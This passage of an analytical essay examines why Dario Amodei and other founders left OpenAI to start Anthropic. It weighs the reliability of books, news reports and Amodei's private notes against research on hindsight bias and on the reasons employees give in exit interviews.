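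This is a serious charge against the founders, but it does less to explain why they left. It refutes the popular belief that they wanted OpenAI to slow down, a motive they never claimed in their main accounts of leaving. It also makes the power explanation somewhat more plausible, since people who agree about building the technology quickly can still fight over who controls it. Hao concludes that the split was about both safety and power.

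She also says that after GPT-2, Amodei argued to his colleagues that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have a long lead over competitors and time to make the models safe. Altman agreed that OpenAI should keep scaling. But the plan required whoever ran OpenAI to be willing to leave a valuable model unreleased, and OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale within weeks of introducing it. Amodei had pushed for speed on the understanding that OpenAI would hold the models back, so he had good reason to care who made that decision. In 2022, when he was the one deciding whether to release Claude, he held the model back until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

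## How reliable the sources are, and what hindsight may have added

Almost everyone who has explained the departures in detail had something to gain by the time they spoke, and most spoke years after the events. They could still be right, but their reliability depends on whether they were in a position to know, whether they benefit from being believed, how soon they spoke, and whether they heard the story from the same few people as everyone else.

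### The companies and the founders

OpenAI's and Anthropic's first statements are early and well informed, but tactful, so their pleasantries are nearly worthless as evidence. The statements are most useful where a company mentions something it didn't need to, such as OpenAI's remark that the new group would probably do less product work.

In 2021 Anthropic's founders risked a good deal by talking about a quarrel with OpenAI, but the quarrel has since become part of their brand. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that as the company established itself, it emphasized the contrast between its own principled caution and Altman's supposed recklessness. By 2026, according to the Journal report in To Vima, people inside Anthropic spoke of selling the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei had told colleagues that the court fight between Altman and Musk was like the one between Hitler and Stalin.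 We should therefore expect the founders' public account to have become harsher even if their memories hadn't changed.

The founders are still the only people who know directly what they wanted. But they weren't independent of one another in 2020, and since then they have presumably explained the company's origins to hundreds of recruits. If all seven say they shared a vision, that is only slightly stronger evidence than one of them saying so.

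The differences between their accounts are more informative. Daniela Amodei says they were running towards something, while her brother Dario now says he couldn't trust the people he worked for. If Anthropic had agreed on one official story, its president and chief executive would probably have given more similar accounts, so the emphasis each gives may be fairly honest.

### Two books and a newspaper report

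Warwick's review of *Empire of AI* says Hao interviewed around 260 people for the book, but the number appears in a passage written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The evidence about the split is weaker than that total suggests, because Hao was writing about a whole industry. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she describes travelling to Kenya to meet workers who had read some of the worst material on the internet so that OpenAI could build a filter. Those workers had no way of knowing why Dario Amodei resigned. Warwick also mentions interviews with "scores" of current and former OpenAI employees, and only some of those are relevant here.

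OpenAI and Altman declined to cooperate with Hao, and Warwick adds that executives kept Hao off the premises. Readers therefore get Altman's side mostly through other people, but OpenAI also could not offer access in return for kinder treatment.

Hao's opinions make her more believable on some points and less on others. She told Scientific American that AI companies are empires and that the pursuit of AGI is "a faith-based idea". In *Gods and Demons* she says the people who fear AGI and the people who can't wait for it are preaching from the same bible. Her claim that Amodei sincerely thought Altman's behaviour could endanger humanity is more believable because a more cynical motive would have suited her argument better. Her conclusion that the split was also about power deserves a bit more caution, since she would be inclined to find a struggle for power in almost any quarrel between AI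 executives.

Even after all this reporting, Hao told Scientific American it was "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believes what he says about AGI or just finds it politically useful. Outsiders should probably be at least as cautious about saying what Amodei was thinking.

Keach Hagey had the access to Altman that Hao lacked. According to OPEX Society's *The Optimist*, a promotional description of her biography, she conducted more than 250 interviews and spent hours with Altman. All Global News' *Sam Altman Biography*, which covers a 2025 interview with her, also reports that he took part. Altman was displeased when he learned of the book, and Hagey prepared to write it without him, but he changed his mind as her research progressed and gave her several long interviews. She told the interviewer that he had not responded to the finished book.

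The other people on the publisher's list are Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, colleagues and investors. So Hagey probably heard more from his side than Hao did, and Hao probably heard more from his critics. Both books still describe serious distrust of Altman inside OpenAI. Altman helped Hagey but refused to help Hao, so their similar conclusions are better corroboration than two books by people with the same contacts would be.

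The 2026 Journal report isn't a third independent source, because it continues the reporting behind Hagey's book. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the book grew out of a profile of Altman that Hagey and Berber Jin published in the Journal in spring 2023, and the same two journalists wrote the 2026 report. They may have found new people to talk to each time, but they probably also went back to the earlier ones.

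Hagey and Jin's report has a different strength because it makes neither side look good. They write that the Amodeis began shouting at Altman and that Altman denied his own words. A source protecting the siblings' reputation would probably have left out the shouting.

### Amodei's notes

Amodei's notes are the most important private record, but the journalists who obtained them have published only short passages. *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, by ope1, says the 200-odd pages are titled "My Experience with OpenAI" and that Amodei marked them as private. He doesn't seem to have written them for the press, but a person can keep private notes to build a case, and someone who writes 200 pages about his workplace probably leaves out the days when things went well.

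The dates are also uncertain, because "My Experience with OpenAI" sounds more like the title of an account compiled in hindsight than of a diary. Parts of it may come from the day of the events, and other parts from months later, when Amodei had already decided to leave. In the passage that thezvi quotes, The New Yorker introduces his complaint about the betrayal of the Charter with "Amodei recalled". That complaint, the best-known line about the Microsoft deal, may therefore be something he remembered later, though he could have recalled it in a note from the same summer.

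Amodei's account looks accurate where outsiders can compare it with other documents, as with the merger provision. This is good reason to trust him about what was in a contract, but weaker reason to trust him about what was said in a private conversation, when he was angry and there is no document to check his account against.

Somebody chose to give the notes to journalists, and then Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz chose what to print. thezvi thought the article was written partly in a "make it look suspicious" style and included some details the writers could have cut. His criticism is more persuasive because he agrees with the article's conclusion and thinks it is obvious that Altman can't be trusted.

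Farrow and Marantz found no smoking gun in Amodei's notes or in the documents Sutskever assembled for the board in 2023, which included some seventy pages of Slack messages. Selection makes this more informative, because whoever released the notes had no obvious reason to hold back the worst parts, and the journalists would certainly have printed a clear, provable lie about safety. So the 200 pages probably don't contain one.

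The timing of all this publicity should make readers more careful about who supplied a story, but it doesn't count against a document that already existed in 2019. According to ope1, the New Yorker published its article on 6 April 2026, a few weeks after the two companies had fallen out in public over the Pentagon. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. On 14 April, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed in a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, whether any of the legal issues could change OpenAI's course before a listing at an estimated $1 trillion, which they expected within weeks. An unflattering story about Altman was worth a lot of money to his competitors that spring. But journalists also had an ordinary reason to publish then, because the public was suddenly interested.

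### Few witnesses and many reports

Hao, Hagey, Roose, and Farrow and Marantz conducted well over 700 interviews in total. But only four people were in the conference room when Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him. Apparently only two were present when he promised Dario Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Altman, Amodei and one unnamed colleague took part in the argument over the merger provision. Every account of these scenes must originally come from one of those few people.

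A second report adds evidence only if it comes from a second witness. Suppose a person who was in the conference room is three times as likely to say that Altman denied his own words if that is true as if it is false. A reader who starts out undecided should be 75 percent confident after hearing from that person. A second witness who is equally reliable and hasn't talked to the first raises the reader's confidence to 90 percent. If another journalist instead interviews the first witness again, it stays at 75 percent, because the reader has learned only that the witness tells the story consistently.

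The Journal's and The New Yorker's accounts of the meeting differ enough that neither is simply a copy of the other. Both reports of Altman's denial may still come from the same retelling, but nobody outside the newsrooms knows whether they do.

Sources in this group also had unusually many chances to compare stories. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that people in effective altruism, a movement many of OpenAI's safety staff belonged to, largely worked, lived, partied and dated among themselves in Silicon Valley. In such a circle, a story about Altman could circulate for five years before a journalist heard it from several people who all sincerely believed they knew it was true.

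The most reliable claims are therefore those on which people with opposite interests agree. For example, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirm their pact about Altman's resignation, and Altman admits accusing the Amodeis of something. These admissions are stronger evidence than the accounts of another dozen anonymous former employees would be, because the people making them would have preferred a different story.

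### How knowing the ending changes memory

Honest witnesses who were present can also misremember what they thought. The best-known evidence comes from a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a little-known 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four possible outcomes had been.

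He divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the account. He also told the other four how the war had ended, giving each a different ending, so at least three of them had false information. Students who didn't know the ending gave the British about a 34 percent chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 21 percent, and those told that the Gurkhas had won put it at 38 percent. The two victories couldn't both have happened, so even a false ending raised the students' estimates.

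The students also changed their minds about which facts in the account had mattered, which is probably the result most relevant to OpenAI. In 2020, a customer list that left out some customers might have been deceptive or just out of date. After a board has fired the chief executive for not being consistently candid, the same list looks like an early sign of the problem. Someone telling the story now could get every detail right and still turn a minor annoyance into a major reason for leaving.

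In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they still rated it as too likely. So asking a founder what he thought "at the time" doesn't help much. In a third experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to guess how others who didn't know it would have answered, and they overestimated the others' foresight. Former colleagues who now say that Amodei had seen through Altman by 2020 could easily be overestimating his foresight in the same way.

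These students were judging a war they had just read about, but another study tested people's memory of their own predictions. *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes how Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen when Richard Nixon visited China in 1972, including whether he would meet Mao Zedong. After the trip, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. Those who had thought a meeting unlikely tended to remember having thought it likely. About three-quarters of the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and the effect was stronger after a few months than after two weeks. Fischhoff and Beyth called this a "knew it all along" attitude.

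FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of psychology replications, lists three attempts to repeat experiments from Fischhoff's famous 1975 paper on hindsight bias, of which one succeeded and two failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), who ran one of the failed attempts, suggested that the original experiment replicates poorly. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and again found hindsight bias. The effect therefore seems to exist at least under those conditions, but the 1975 figures are not a reliable measure of its exact size.

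Unlike the participants in these studies, the founders have had to explain why they quit a job, and they own billions of dollars in shares whose value might depend on the answer. They had thought much harder about their decision than the students had about the Gurkhas, which should make their memories somewhat more reliable. But they have also had years rather than months to forget, and they know very well how things turned out.

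Fischhoff's students moved their estimates by only about 20 points, not enough to make them certain of something they would otherwise have thought absurd. If memory for reasons works similarly, hindsight could lead people to remember a moderate worry about Altman as their main reason for leaving, but it is much less likely to have created the worry.

### Why the first explanation can be the less honest one

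The reasoning so far favours early accounts over late ones. But relying too much on that rule is risky, because research has found that people leaving a job often tell only part of the truth, out of politeness.

*Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, by König, Richter and Isak, reviews studies that compared the reasons employees gave for leaving during exit interviews with what they said later. In one, Lefkowitz and Katz (1969) found only a weak match between the reasons given in the interview and those in a follow-up questionnaire. The leavers seemed to have withheld opinions and adjusted their reasons to sound more acceptable. König and colleagues cite several other studies that found similar distortion, including one by Zarandona and Camuso (1985).

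*Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) describes another comparison, involving professional employees who had resigned. Over three successive years, the reasons that managers recorded in exit interviews did not correlate significantly with those in questionnaires the company mailed out afterwards. Leavers may want references, and managers in particular don't want to burn bridges.

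Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees, 44 of them managers, how they felt about twelve aspects of their jobs and how fully they would express those feelings in an exit interview, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Managers who felt relatively good about their immediate boss averaged 4.56, and those who felt worse averaged 3.22. Among the other employees the gap was much smaller, 3.94 against 3.67. The sample was small, and the participants were predicting what they would do rather than actually resigning. But the result would make sense if managers with a bad boss have the most to lose by saying so. This may be relevant to Dario Amodei, who was a senior manager and reported directly to Altman.

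The best numbers come from *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (Campion, 1991), a study of everyone who left regular jobs at one university in 1987. When someone left, their supervisor filled in a form and picked one reason from a list. Three to 15 months after the departures, Campion sent separate questionnaires to the former employees and their supervisors, asking each to explain the departure in their own words. He had all three accounts for 278 people.

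| Reason for leaving | University's files | Supervisors, asked later | Former employees, asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or a better career opportunity | 30.7% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Dissatisfaction with the supervisor | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |

*Each figure is a share of all the reasons that source gave.*

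The official files almost never recorded a complaint about the supervisor, but former employees often mentioned one. Supervisors almost never did, even when Campion asked them again and told them to ignore what was on the form. Some of the difference comes from the form, which allowed only one reason and required an explanation for awkward ones. Campion also wasn't comparing two accounts from the same leaver, as Lefkowitz and Katz did, because the supervisor had given the first one. That makes his study a weaker test of whether leavers change their story, but a rather good model of December 2020, when OpenAI wrote the announcement and selected the quotations. If Amodei left because of his boss, the announcement was unlikely to say so.

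Campion's results also suggest that the official reason is usually incomplete rather than false. In 71 percent of cases, the single reason in the file was among those the former employee gave later, but the file and the employee matched completely in only 37 percent. By analogy, the people who left OpenAI probably did want to do less product work and more research, as the company announced, and probably had other reasons that nobody mentioned.

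A friendly farewell may make people less likely to criticize their former employer. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job, 67 of whom had had an exit interview. Those who had one felt more attached to the company and had complained about it less, apparently because they felt it had treated them more fairly. Companies that hold such interviews may be nicer places to work, so the interviews may not have caused the difference. Still, the compliments that Altman and Amodei exchanged in December 2020 could have delayed criticism without either man lying.

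None of this proves that the later accounts are true. Campion's former employees may have grown more bitter after they left, or found it easier on their pride to blame a boss than to admit they had failed to get promoted. Researchers usually trust the later answers because people who have left have less to fear and little to gain. A former university clerk who blamed her supervisor in a confidential questionnaire gained nothing from it. Amodei blames his former boss in public while competing with him for customers, so that reasoning only partly applies to him.

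### When each claim became public

A claim produced by hindsight should appear late and be absent from older records. The dates below allow at least a rough check. The third column covers records made before 2021, even if they became public much later.

| Claim | First public appearance | Record from before 2021 | Only after Altman's dismissal in November 2023? | Does the other side dispute it? |
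|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leavers wanted a more research-focused organization of their own | December 2020, OpenAI's notice | Amodei's memo from his last weeks at OpenAI | No | Not in substance |
| The split followed differences after the Microsoft deal | May 2021, Waters and Kruppa | OpenAI's June 2019 memo, on the terms only | No | Amodei himself denies that dislike of the deal was the reason |
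| Altman denied that the merger provision existed | April 2026, The New Yorker | Possibly Amodei's notes | Yes | Altman doesn't remember it |
| Amodei and others asked the board to remove Altman | November 2023, The New York Times | None public | Yes, the same month | Hao gives a milder version |
| The leavers thought Altman was dishonest | A hint in November 2024, then Hao's book in 2025 | Amodei's notes, if he wrote the relevant parts before leaving | Yes | Altman says he doesn't think he misled people he did business with |
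| Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him | Spring 2026 for the detailed accounts | Amodei's notes | Yes | Altman admits only to a charge of "political behavior" |
| Amodei wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired | Sutskever's deposition of October 2025 | None for the demand itself | Yes | Sutskever wasn't sure of the exact terms |
| Brockman proposed selling AGI to governments | 2024, as hearsay on a podcast | Amodei's email of December 2017 | Yes | OpenAI denies ever considering a sale |

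Six of the eight claims came out only after OpenAI's board had fired Altman. Their late dates are not evidence that the firing shaped people's memories, because a claim may become public long after someone first believes it. One of the six is the plan to sell AGI, for which there is an email from 2017. Amodei objected to the plan in writing at the time, but the story stayed out of the press for about seven years. The firing made journalists curious about OpenAI's past, Musk's lawsuit then forced the release of many documents, and people who had kept quiet for years saw that others were already talking.

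Hindsight could have added little to the Microsoft claim, because the Financial Times printed it a year and a half before ChatGPT came out and two and a half years before the board fired Altman. At most, the newspaper's sources may have been influenced by OpenAI's second Microsoft deal, of March 2021. The two companies' later actions could only have made the claim look more important.

Amodei denies the earliest specific explanation, and the one he now stresses didn't appear for years. The exit-interview research makes it more believable that "direction" was a polite substitute for a complaint about the chief executive, much as a university supervisor might write "career opportunity" on a form. But it can't rule out that Amodei has changed his story, or that the newspaper's informants had different reasons from his.

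### How much of the dishonesty story could be hindsight

Amodei says that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders before he left, that this was the deciding reason he left, and, when he speaks for the group, that the others felt the same. Hindsight is more likely to have distorted some of these claims than others.

The first part is fairly safe to believe, because even if he compiled some of the notes late, it would be strange to write a private file about his boss's deceptions without distrusting him. The internal messages in which he called Altman and OpenAI "evil" are weaker evidence, because by 2023 OpenAI was his main competitor and had started the chatbot race.

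The second part is much more vulnerable to hindsight. When Amodei told Emily Chang that disagreements over safety would not have been enough to make him leave, he was judging what he would have done in a situation that never occurred. There is no record from 2020 of him ranking his reasons, so he has to reconstruct the ranking, and he now knows of later events that fit distrust far better than a research bet.

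Suppose Altman had run OpenAI without scandal, no board had ever fired him, and Microsoft had bought the company outright in 2023 and closed its safety teams. Amodei would have had the same notes and the same memories of the merger provision. But he would very likely be telling interviewers, perhaps as sincerely as he speaks now, that he left because he could see what Microsoft's money would do, and journalists would be quoting his line about the Charter as the main explanation.

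The third part has the weakest support. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that, beginning with the split, more and more people who feared catastrophic AI came to see Altman "in the worst light possible", and eventually as a pathological liar. She describes a gradual change across a whole community that began well before November 2023. The other founders belonged to that community, so by 2026 they may sincerely have remembered sharing a distrust of him in 2020 that some of them developed only in 2021 or 2022. Without notes they wrote at the time, nobody can tell whether this happened.

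If people start complaining about Altman only after some years, they may have been keeping quiet until then, or hindsight may have made them judge him more harshly. Amodei's private notes could help show which is true of him. If he was keeping quiet, his complaints from early 2020 should be about as strong as the ones he makes now. If hindsight is the main explanation, he should sound irritated in the older entries and damning only in the later ones. The dates on his notes would therefore be more useful than most of their contents. He wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." If he wrote that soon after the confrontation in early 2020, it is strong evidence that distrust helped to drive him out. If he wrote it in his last weeks at OpenAI, when he was also writing the memo about market and public-good companies, he had already decided to leave and may have been explaining the decision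 to himself.
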